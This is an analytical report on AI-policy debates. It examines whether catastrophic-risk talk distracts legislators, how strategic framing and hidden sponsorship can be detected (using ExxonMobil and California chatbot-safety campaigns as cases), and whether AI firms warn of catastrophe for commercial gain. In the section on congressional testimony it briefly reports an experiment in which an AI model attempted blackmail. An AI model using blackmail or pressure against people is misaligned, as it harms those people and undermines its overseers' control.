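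Even this regression can mislead. It misses displacement within the same quarter, when a chair gives April's only slot to one subject instead of the other. A new chair could also hold more hearings of one kind and fewer of the other for reasons unrelated to competition between them. Sudden events help with the second problem, because nobody in Congress chose their timing. For example, a researcher could check whether congressional work on chatbots and children slowed in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, compared with the same weeks in other election years. But Congress was returning from recess then, and one event can't support much of a conclusion.

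### Which data would settle the question for legislatures

Existing records are too sparse or too coarse to test whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to others. Hung and colleagues counted fewer than ten federal documents a month, spread over 24 risks. A series of hearings would be a closer measure of policymakers' limited attention, but Blumenthal's subcommittee held only six, too few for a regression to find a pattern.

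A better dataset would cover every congressional committee and record every hearing, drafting session and floor vote on any subject, with its length. It needs subjects outside AI because attention to catastrophic risks may reduce attention to housing or transport rather than to other AI work. Members' questions would show which risks came up in hearings with broad titles. The most useful record would be how committee staff divide their hours, but Congress does not publish that. Researchers would have to ask the staff, preferably while the work is going on, because people don't reliably remember what they dropped or why.

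The 50 states offer a better comparison than Congress because their legislative sessions differ greatly in length. If limited time causes crowding out, a burst of concern about catastrophic AI should reduce other AI work most where sessions are shortest. If the effect is the same everywhere, limited time is probably not the cause.

Researchers could adapt Schiff and Schiff's email experiment by sending some state legislators a briefing on catastrophic risks, some a briefing on present harms, some both and some neither, then tracking the bills they sponsored and the hearings they requested over the next session. If those who received only the catastrophic briefing sponsored fewer bills on present harms than those who received nothing, the distraction claim would have its first direct support from lawmakers' behaviour. A single email would have a small effect, so the researchers might need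 several rounds of briefings, and legislators who talked to one another would blur the differences between the groups.

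## How can strategic framing be detected?

Some critics claim not only that one AI risk distracts from another, but that particular people choose which risks to talk about because it helps them. This is an accusation of strategic framing, which means choosing a description for its effect rather than its accuracy. Whether the accusation is true depends on what speakers believe and why they chose their words. Outsiders can't observe either, so they have to infer both from documents, dates, money and the policies a speaker asks for.

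Strategic framing can consist entirely of true statements. For example, a campaigner might think extinction is the gravest danger from AI but talk to voters only about jobs because that wins votes.

### Four claims that look alike

Suppose someone says that chatbots harm teenagers, so apps should check their users' ages. Four different things could be going on:

- **A false claim.** A company cites research on age checks that does not exist.
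- **A true claim chosen for effect.** The harm is real, but a company talks about age checks to keep attention off how its own chatbot behaves.
- **A sincere claim that happens to pay.** An executive believes every word, and the company also sells age checks.
- **A claim made for an undisclosed sponsor.** A parents' group makes the argument with a company's money and does not mention the company.

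Strategic framing means choosing a true claim for its effect. It can overlap with false claims and hidden sponsorship but doesn't have to, since a person making a false claim may be honestly mistaken and a sponsored group may have held its view long before it was funded. Checking the facts exposes a false claim and checking the funding exposes a hidden sponsor, but neither shows why someone chose to stress one risk.

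Public arguments often mix the question of whether a risk is real with disputes over motive and remedy. When OpenAI published a child safety plan in April 2026, Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, agreed that AI was a new threat to children but called the plan an attempt at good publicity, according to Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). Golin disputed OpenAI's motive and its remedy, and a study proving that chatbots harm children would not have settled either dispute.

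The table lists the main tests, starting with the one that gives the most direct evidence of what a speaker believes.

| Test | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare what one speaker tells different audiences | Private and public documents from the same years | Audiences need different detail, and leaked papers may be unrepresentative |
| Compare the stated risk with the policy asked for | The text of bills and the speaker's exact position | A sincere speaker may ask only for what can pass |
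| Compare the timing of statements with bills | Dated statements and a legislative calendar | Everyone talks about a subject when a bill is live |
| Ask whether the claim costs the speaker anything | The speaker's finances and alternatives | A costly claim can buy a good reputation, and a free one can be sincere |
| Trace funding and copied text | Lobbyists' LD-2 reports, election filings, advertising data, web links | Sponsors often fund people who already agree with them |
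| Code the frames in many texts | A large sample, written rules and at least two coders | Coders may share the same mistaken assumption |

### ExxonMobil's private and public statements

Comparing what a company tells different audiences requires documents that companies rarely release. Journalists obtained internal ExxonMobil papers on climate change, and the oil company then published many of them to support its claim that the press had quoted selectively. It challenged people to read them all. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, and compared the papers with the company's scientific publications and its "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* laid out like opinion articles.

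Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents and recorded whether each acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by people. They treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable in documents up to 1990, and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable in documents up to 1995, because those were the years in which the UN's climate panel reached each conclusion. The percentages below cover only documents that took a position.

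| Type of document | Dates | Number taking a position | Acknowledged climate change | Expressed only unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 1982–2014 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal documents | 1977–1995 | 20 | 80% | at most 5% |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal documents (17 per cent) purely acknowledged climate change, while 11 mixed acknowledgement with doubt and 4 expressed only doubt. One would expect this from scientists writing around 1980. An internal briefing from 1982 said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but gave a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. There is still a weaker contrast, since 14 of the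 18 internal documents (78 per cent) acknowledged climate change at least in part, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials (19 per cent).

Another difficulty is that nearly all the internal documents predate 1990, while most of the advertorials that cast doubt came later. But the science was becoming more certain, so there should have been less doubt in the later advertorials. The company's peer-reviewed papers also contradicted its advertorials from the same years.

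Messages to different audiences can differ for innocent reasons, because an advertisement has less room for detail than a scientific report. Here, though, the advertisements kept the uncertainties and left out the conclusions. The percentages show only that the messages differed, but Exxon's communications plan is direct evidence that the company chose this emphasis for its effect on an audience. Exxon drew up the plan in 1980 to reach opinion leaders who were not scientists, and by 1988–89 one of its goals was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions".

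### The company's objections

ExxonMobil first responded by denying that it had suppressed climate research. The researchers answered in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) that they had never accused it of this. Their paper had credited the company with contributing to climate science.

In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published more specific objections in the journal that had carried the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* summarises them. The best one is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. The advertisements from before the merger were Mobil's, while the internal papers came overwhelmingly from Exxon, and testing whether a company tells two audiences different things requires comparing statements from the same company.

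Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded with new documents in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. In a 1983 report they cite, Mobil noted that burning fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature and that governments might restrict their use if the public became alarmed. Mobil also helped write a 1995 primer that rejected contrarian arguments about warming. The merged company ran advertisements expressing doubt, including one in 2000 that called climate models unreliable. This evidence largely answers the objection, although there is much less evidence of what Mobil's staff believed than of what Exxon's staff believed.

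Swarup also objected that the study covered less than 3 per cent of the advertorials, and that the campaign group Greenpeace had picked them. Most of the remaining advertorials had nothing to do with climate. In an addendum published the same month, Supran and Oreskes searched the newspaper's archive themselves and examined 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72 per cent) expressed doubt and 8 (21 per cent) acknowledged climate change. The original study had found 81 and 12 per cent. The wider search was somewhat more favourable to the company, so the objection had some merit, but doubt still predominated.

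Swarup also cited a critical review of the study's method by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, and said Neuendorf had written it at ExxonMobil's request. According to Supran and Oreskes, Swarup did not mention in the comment that the company had paid her. ExxonMobil attacked the researchers for taking money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity, although they had declared this funding in the paper. Neither payment shows whether the researchers classified the documents correctly, but readers can check, because the researchers published the quotations behind each decision.

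Researchers have nothing like this archive for AI companies, though private messages are beginning to come out. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal OpenAI Slack messages. But researchers can't calculate reliable percentages from a handful of leaked messages, because whoever leaks them chooses which ones to release.

### Remedy, timing and cost

Researchers can apply three of the other tests using only public records. A California dispute over chatbots and children shows how much these tests can reveal and how often they leave a sincere explanation possible.

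In 2025, lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed a child-safety bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media also prepared competing ballot measures. In January 2026 they dropped these and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Its main provisions included age checks, parental controls, and bans on advertising aimed at children and on chatbots that manipulate children through simulated romance (Common Sense Media, 2026).

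OpenAI's first ballot measure offered a weak remedy for the risk it named. It largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's measure would have banned children from some AI systems, according to Local News Matters. Under the terms of both, the measure with more votes would have prevailed, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stronger one. It looks as if OpenAI named a serious risk in order to prevent a strong remedy, but it may also have thought that existing law was adequate and that its rival's bans were badly designed.

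The joint measure required more. In March, the privacy group EPIC and other organisations urged OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that it was too narrow and limited families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. The limit on lawsuits is better evidence of strategy than the narrowness, because every negotiated measure is narrower than somebody wants, while restricting lawsuits does nothing to make a chatbot safer for a child and could save the company a great deal of money. However, companies often argue that clear rules should replace unpredictable litigation, and some believe it.

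OpenAI backed stronger rules only after a bill, a hostile ballot measure and several lawsuits, which suggests that it was responding to pressure. Yet pressure can also change minds, and the deaths of teenagers gave the company new reasons for concern as well as new legal risks. Timing is better evidence of strategic framing when a speaker's statements follow a legislative calendar and the underlying facts have not changed. ExxonMobil is a clearer example. Supran and Oreskes found nine advertorials expressing doubt about climate change in 1997 alone, the year governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and one of them urged readers not to rush to a decision at Kyoto. No scientific discovery that year explains why there were so many.

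Some of the evidence on whether OpenAI backs rules that burden it is in the company's favour. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in its own name to support Senate Bill 1119, which sets safety rules for children's use of companion chatbots and so applies to its best-known product. A company that only wanted to look concerned could have stayed silent. Still, the letter went to the governor at the end of the legislative session, when supporting a bill demands less of a company than it does while legislators are still arguing over the text, and a large company can absorb the cost of complying more easily than a small competitor.

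Jacob Coxon made a clearer sacrifice in September, when he gave up shares in Anthropic to warn about extinction. Sacrifices like this are strong evidence that a speaker is sincere, but not that the speaker is right. It would also be unfair to treat everyone who sacrifices nothing as insincere, because some speakers, such as an academic who warns about biased hiring software, usually have nothing to give up.

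### The coalition that left out its sponsor

A separate group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, campaigned for the same California measure and asked child-safety organisations to endorse it. Its emails and website marketing did not mention OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports the San Francisco Standard's finding that OpenAI was the coalition's biggest funder and, by the newspaper's description, paid for all of it. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the group, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that learning this had left "a very grimy feeling".

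OpenAI had publicly announced its support for the measure in January alongside Common Sense Media, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that the company had pledged $10 million to the effort. A careful recipient of the emails could have worked out the connection. But the coalition obscured that the request itself came from OpenAI, and this changed how much weight the endorsements deserved. A legislator who sees a list of child-safety groups behind a bill takes it as the judgement of independent people who know the subject. Some of those people said afterwards that they would have judged differently, or at least that they felt misled.

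The funding doesn't show whether OpenAI sincerely wanted to protect children. Common Sense Media, which had spent the previous year fighting OpenAI, openly supported the measure. Gizmodo pointed out that Sam Altman heads a company that provides age verification, which the measure would have required. Altman therefore had an interest in the measure, but Common Sense Media had its own reasons for planning age checks, and Gizmodo had no evidence that Altman's other business was behind them.

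### Tracing sponsors through links and advertising data

Reporters learned about the coalition largely because people it had approached were willing to talk. When nobody talks, reporters have to rely on records, which are often incomplete. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Public First's nonprofit, on the other side, does not have to either, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, although Anthropic disclosed its own gift. LD-2 reports also help little because they generally do not cover appeals to the public.

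Investigators therefore look for traces that campaigns leave online. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, began with posts on X that contained shortened web links. Each link passed through the same intermediate address, with a code for the person posting and the campaign, before reaching the article it promoted. Many of the final addresses carried a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers by the click. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, found more than 8,000 such posts. Most were unrelated to AI, but at least two dozen campaigns were about it, and more than 80 influencers had taken part in them.

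This is good evidence of who ran the campaigns and that the posts were probably paid for, but much weaker evidence of who paid. Several campaigns promoted sales of Nvidia's chips to China, which would benefit Nvidia, but the Trump administration and some investors wanted those sales too. Only one post carried an advertisement label and named Build American AI. Three of the articles that the influencers promoted urged caution about AI, which counts against the theory that a single industry funder paid for all the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies, so its choice of target was predictable, but anyone can follow the same links and check.

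Advertising data can help show how a group recruited its supporters. Build American AI said that more than 500,000 people had joined it as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* used figures from Google and Meta to show that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or roughly a dollar per person. Those people may still agree with the group, but the total reflects its advertising budget more than public enthusiasm.

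A sponsor can also blame a contractor. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the Midas Project had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge. Payment records do not always show what the payer knew. Hidden payments are also easy to arrange. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reported that 35 per cent of the TikTok influencers it approached in a sting agreed to promote election candidates without disclosing the payment.

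Accusations of hidden sponsorship can also serve the accuser's interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One group had written posts in English saying that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). OpenAI builds data centres and would gain if people came to see opposition to them as a foreign plot. Only OpenAI can see its users' accounts, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. Even if the analysis is entirely correct, the posts may have been true, and the Americans who voted against data centres in November could have judged from their own electricity bills.

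### Coding frames and checking agreement

An analyst who closely reads a few speeches is prone to notice whatever fits the accusation of strategic framing. Coding reduces this risk. The analyst writes down rules for recognising each frame, applies them to every document in a sample, and has a second person independently apply them to some of the documents.

Simple agreement between the two is a poor measure, because coders who put nearly everything in one category will agree often by luck. Researchers commonly use Krippendorff's alpha instead:

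alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the ExxonMobil study, both researchers coded a random 36 of the 187 documents. They judged each document's overall position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, and its position on whether climate change was serious, and agreed 89 per cent of the time on each. Alpha was 0.85 for the first judgement but 0.77 for the second, because most of the documents said nothing about seriousness and two coders would often have agreed by chance that there was no position to record.

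High agreement shows that two people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are good. The coders here were the two researchers who had designed the study, and it is hard to hide from a coder that a text is an advertisement. The rules can also miss framing that relies on true claims. In their addendum, Supran and Oreskes found 15 advertisements from 2005 onwards that counted as acknowledging climate change. Fourteen did so only by implication, usually by discussing ways to cut emissions, and 13 used the word "risk". None stated outright that climate change was real and caused by people. A tally of acknowledgement and doubt would record an improvement, although the company may only have moved from disputable claims to true ones chosen for effect.

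*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) used software to find which words and topics distinguished the company's public documents from its private ones, then examined the advertisements by hand. Compared with its private documents, ExxonMobil's public ones disproportionately used "risk" and referred to consumers' "demand" for energy. Researchers using this method don't have to guess the frames in advance. It would also suit AI companies' blog posts and testimony, if private documents were available for comparison.

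Language models can code thousands of texts with little effort. But Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that the models' scores of policy documents vary with the prompt and the model, and that the assumptions behind the scores are rarely visible. Getting the same answer from a model twice doesn't show that the answer is correct. A sound procedure would have two people code a random sample first, compare the model's scores with both of theirs, and report how the results change under several prompts. Removing speakers' names from the texts would also help, since a model may otherwise score a statement based on what it learned about the company in training.

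### How much one mismatch proves

None of these tests gives a yes or no answer, and how far a result should change an analyst's mind depends on three numbers. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, the analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a speaker is framing a risk strategically, and that the stated risk and the requested policy fail to match in 60 per cent of strategic cases and 10 per cent of sincere ones. These figures are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones.

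Of 100 such speakers, 30 are strategic and 18 of them show a mismatch. The other 70 are sincere, and 7 of them show one. That makes 25 speakers with a mismatch, of whom 18 are strategic:

0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72%

One mismatch therefore raises the probability of strategic framing from 30 to 72 per cent, leaving a 28 per cent chance that the speaker is sincere. This result depends heavily on the starting figure, called the prior.

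| Prior probability of strategic framing | After a mismatch | After finding no mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 2% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 30% | 72% | 16% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |
| 70% | 93% | 51% |

Two people can look at the same mismatch and reasonably reach opposite conclusions if one started with a 10 per cent prior that the speaker was being strategic and the other with 70 per cent. They would do better to argue about the prior than about the mismatch. The rate of mismatches among sincere speakers matters just as much, and political compromise can raise it. If 30 per cent of sincere speakers asked for a policy that did not match the risk they described, the probability of strategic framing, given a prior of 30 per cent, would fall from 72 to 46 per cent.

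A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability from 72 per cent to 94 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. A recent deal with legislators, for example, may explain both a company's narrow remedy and its suspicious timing, in which case counting both is close to counting one fact twice. Analysts can also find a mismatch by chance if they run enough tests. If six independent tests each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a sincere speaker, the chance that at least one does is 47 per cent. Anyone who publishes the test a company failed should also publish the ones it passed.

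### Why interest alone proves nothing

Nearly everyone who argues about AI risk has something to gain, so having an interest is weak evidence of strategic framing. Companies want sales and favourable rules, advocacy groups need donors, researchers need grants, and officials need votes. Suppose that 30 per cent of speakers frame a claim strategically, and that all of them have an interest in it, as do 90 per cent of sincere speakers. Learning that a speaker has an interest then raises the probability of strategic framing only from 30 to 32 per cent. People also tend to join organisations whose aims they already share, so their beliefs may not be a result of their salary.

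Having an interest in a policy is a reason to look for better evidence of strategic framing, and that evidence has to meet the same standard for everyone. By the definition used here, some clear examples come from people who oppose the industry or work in government. Trippenbach and colleagues, who fear extinction, openly proposed campaigning on jobs and children instead. The sponsor of Idaho's law on courtroom algorithms switched from racial bias to secrecy when a committee resisted. Neither change of argument required saying anything false. Some of the seventeen academics who wanted evidence-based policy had undisclosed company ties, but those ties don't show whether their argument was right.

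An analyst who starts with a 70 per cent prior that companies frame risks strategically, and a 10 per cent prior that campaigners do, could reach 93 and 40 per cent on identical evidence and appear to have found that companies are worse. There may be good reasons for different priors, such as a record of past deception, but the analyst should state them before applying the tests. The available data also bias the results. Companies register their lobbyists and sometimes have to hand over private papers in lawsuits, whereas a small campaign group may never file a report or face a subpoena. If researchers find strategic framing mainly among companies, part of the reason may be that companies leave more records to search. The same caution applies to accusations that AI companies use their own warnings of catastrophe as a sales technique.

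## Do AI companies warn of catastrophe for commercial advantage?

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that the technology they sell could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. Companies rarely describe their own products this way, so critics look for a motive but disagree about what it is. Some say the warnings attract investment, and others say they lead to rules that keep out competitors. Some researchers think companies use safety work to avoid binding rules, and one prominent commentator complains that Anthropic has warned Congress too little. The executives may also believe what they say.

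### Warnings as advertising

*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour in Jacobin, argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), by the technology critic Paris Marx, makes a similar case and adds that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the practice "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a technology is. Jones thinks most companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the press coverage.

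In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that a warning can be true and still sell, whether or not the speaker intends it to. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds worth the money. This is a claim about the effect of warnings, so evidence about what executives believe can't refute it. Testing it would require finding out whether investors or customers respond to the warnings.

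Some of Serazio's own evidence counts against the idea that AI companies warn of catastrophe for commercial advantage. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, so companies apparently don't use fear when they advertise to customers. Investors are a different audience, but some of them dislike the warnings. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was making business harder by turning the public against AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Amodei replied that the public's opposition came from a lack of trust, which no "glitzy marketing campaign" would repair, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

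Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by then, up from $7 billion the previous October. The warnings didn't ruin the company, but the growth is poor evidence that they helped, because Kahn attributes it partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools.

### Warnings as a barrier to competitors

The economist Bruce Yandle supplied the theory behind the second accusation. In the 1970s he reviewed proposed federal regulations, expecting industry to welcome help in getting rid of costly ones, but found that some companies were afraid of losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competition for a day.

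The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved companies, protected from start-ups and open-source models. He also counts safety researchers as bootleggers if someone pays them to warn about AI. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left them bigger.

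The theory explains who supports a rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The Baptists could be right about alcohol, and Andreessen accepts that critics must still answer the arguments on their merits. He also has the opposite interest, as an investor in start-ups and a major donor to Leading the Future.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (quoted by 404 Media). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*),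 and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Anthropic's fullest reply is *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). In it, Amodei pointed to SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. This California law on the most capable models exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

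Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, saying a regulator would make models wait for approval like drivers at a licensing office. Kahn thought the comparison weakened Sacks's case, because San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

Revenue exemptions address the complaint about start-ups but not the whole accusation. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei denied in July 2026 that he wanted to protect AI companies from competition, and he proposed alternatives to a ban on open-weight models. These included tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. His stated reason for the crackdown was that distillation helps China catch up. But it would also protect Anthropic's models, its most valuable asset, from imitators, so the policy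 fits both the company's commercial interest and its stated fear.

### Safety work as a substitute for law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) examine what companies do with safety research once regulators take notice. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that technology can help its makers avoid existing law or change future law. They class AI evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, as a way to change future law.

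They describe a loop in which companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, but call the science of evaluation "nascent" when lawmakers propose binding rules. Research then continues, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific, and legislation is delayed. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the government. In 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, that the field's immaturity was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

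Open-source releases can serve a similar purpose. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety work is useless or that companies do it in bad faith. The science of evaluation is young, so a company could make this argument honestly. The best sign that a company was using it as an excuse would be that it also opposed modest rules, such as a duty to publish its safety plans, which would help the science mature.

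### Telling lawmakers less than the company believes

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks extinction is a serious danger, accuses Anthropic of playing down the danger. His *Congress Asks Better Questions* covers a House hearing in mid-2025 on competition with China, where Clark testified. Clark told members that extremely powerful AI might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027, and described an experiment in which Anthropic's model had attempted blackmail. But when Representative Neal Dunn asked whether to worry about that, Clark said that publishing such research was the way to deal with the problem. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

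Clark also told the hearing that safety and speed did not currently conflict, comparing safety features to the airbags that help sell cars. Asked about lost jobs, Clark recommended wider use of AI and changes to regulation, and did not repeat Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. When questioned about possible conflicts of interest, Clark said the company's goal was to "win the race" and make reliable technology. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic knows the situation is worse than it tells Congress and that it considers its silence good strategy.

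Sacks attacked Clark for saying too much in an essay for people interested in AI, a few months after Mowshowitz attacked him for saying too little in testimony to politicians. Both complaints could be fair, because the audiences were different. Supran and Oreskes looked for this kind of difference at ExxonMobil, but here Anthropic was milder in front of Congress. The evidence is one hearing, in which members chose the questions, and Amodei's prediction about jobs was already public. Clark did warn members about misuse, blackmail and the pace of progress, so Mowshowitz's complaint is about what he emphasized.

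### What each account predicts

Andreessen argues that if AI developers sincerely believed their product might kill everyone, they would stop making it. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Anthropic usually answers that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have cautious developers among the leaders. A person could sincerely believe this, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models. A company's decision to keep building AI is therefore weak evidence about its sincerity, and its other conduct is more informative.

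| Account | What the company would do | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Stress danger most when it needs money or attention | Warnings that cost it sales, or that began before it had anything to sell |
| Barrier to competitors | Support licences and expensive duties that rivals would struggle to meet | Opposition to such rules |
| Substitute for law | Publish voluntary safety plans and resist binding ones | Support for a binding rule while it could still fail |
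| Understatement | Speak more mildly to lawmakers than to its own staff | The same message to everyone |
| Sincere belief | Say the same in private, and accept losses to reduce the risk | Private dismissal of the danger |

### What founders wrote before they had products

Several founders expressed these fears before starting their AI companies. Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis with a warning about superintelligent machines, two years before co-founding DeepMind. Elon Musk compared AI development to summoning a demon in 2014, nine years before starting xAI. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was the lead author of a 2016 paper on preventing accidents in AI systems, five years before co-founding Anthropic, though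 the paper dealt with practical problems, not extinction.

This weakens the claim that executives invented the danger to sell their current products, but it doesn't show that they had no commercial interest at the time. Altman was already thinking about starting a laboratory and needed backers. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is evidence that Altman took the danger seriously in private. But he was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and who became one of OpenAI's main funders. Musk's own conduct also suggests that people who were sincerely worried early on could still become commercial rivals. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models,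 and in the same month he set up xAI to compete with those laboratories.

### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did hundreds of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

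The executives' signatures are weak evidence for any of the accounts. The sentence proposed no particular law and required no sacrifice from them, so they would have signed it whether they were worried or seeking commercial advantage. The academics' signatures matter more because most of the academics had no AI product to sell, so the industry can't be the only source of the fear.

If AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise their products, it is hard to explain why some didn't join in. Meta was spending heavily on AI and needed investors' approval as much as its competitors did, but its leaders did not sign the warning, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, ridiculed fears of extinction. Meta's behavior fits better with the idea that companies warn of catastrophe to bring about rules that hold back competitors, because Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from rules against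 doing so.

That account also fits OpenAI in 2023. Altman had just recommended that government license AI systems above a certain level of ability, while saying that he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors then, and a licensing system might have kept it there. By 2026, with rivals close behind, Altman was urging Congress to fund testing and not to require approval of models. Having less interest in keeping competitors out would explain the change, but so would a new president who disliked regulation.

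### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

State bills are a better test than statements because each would have placed specific duties on the companies.

| Bill | Main duties | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Safety plans, a means of shutting models down, and liability, for models costing over $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and wanted federal rules | Google and Meta opposed it; Musk supported it |
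| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Endorsed it three weeks before the governor signed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Meta called it a positive step after it became law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 (law) | Similar to SB 53 after the governor's changes | A co-founder thought an earlier version too broad; the company welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Leading the Future later spent millions against its co-author |

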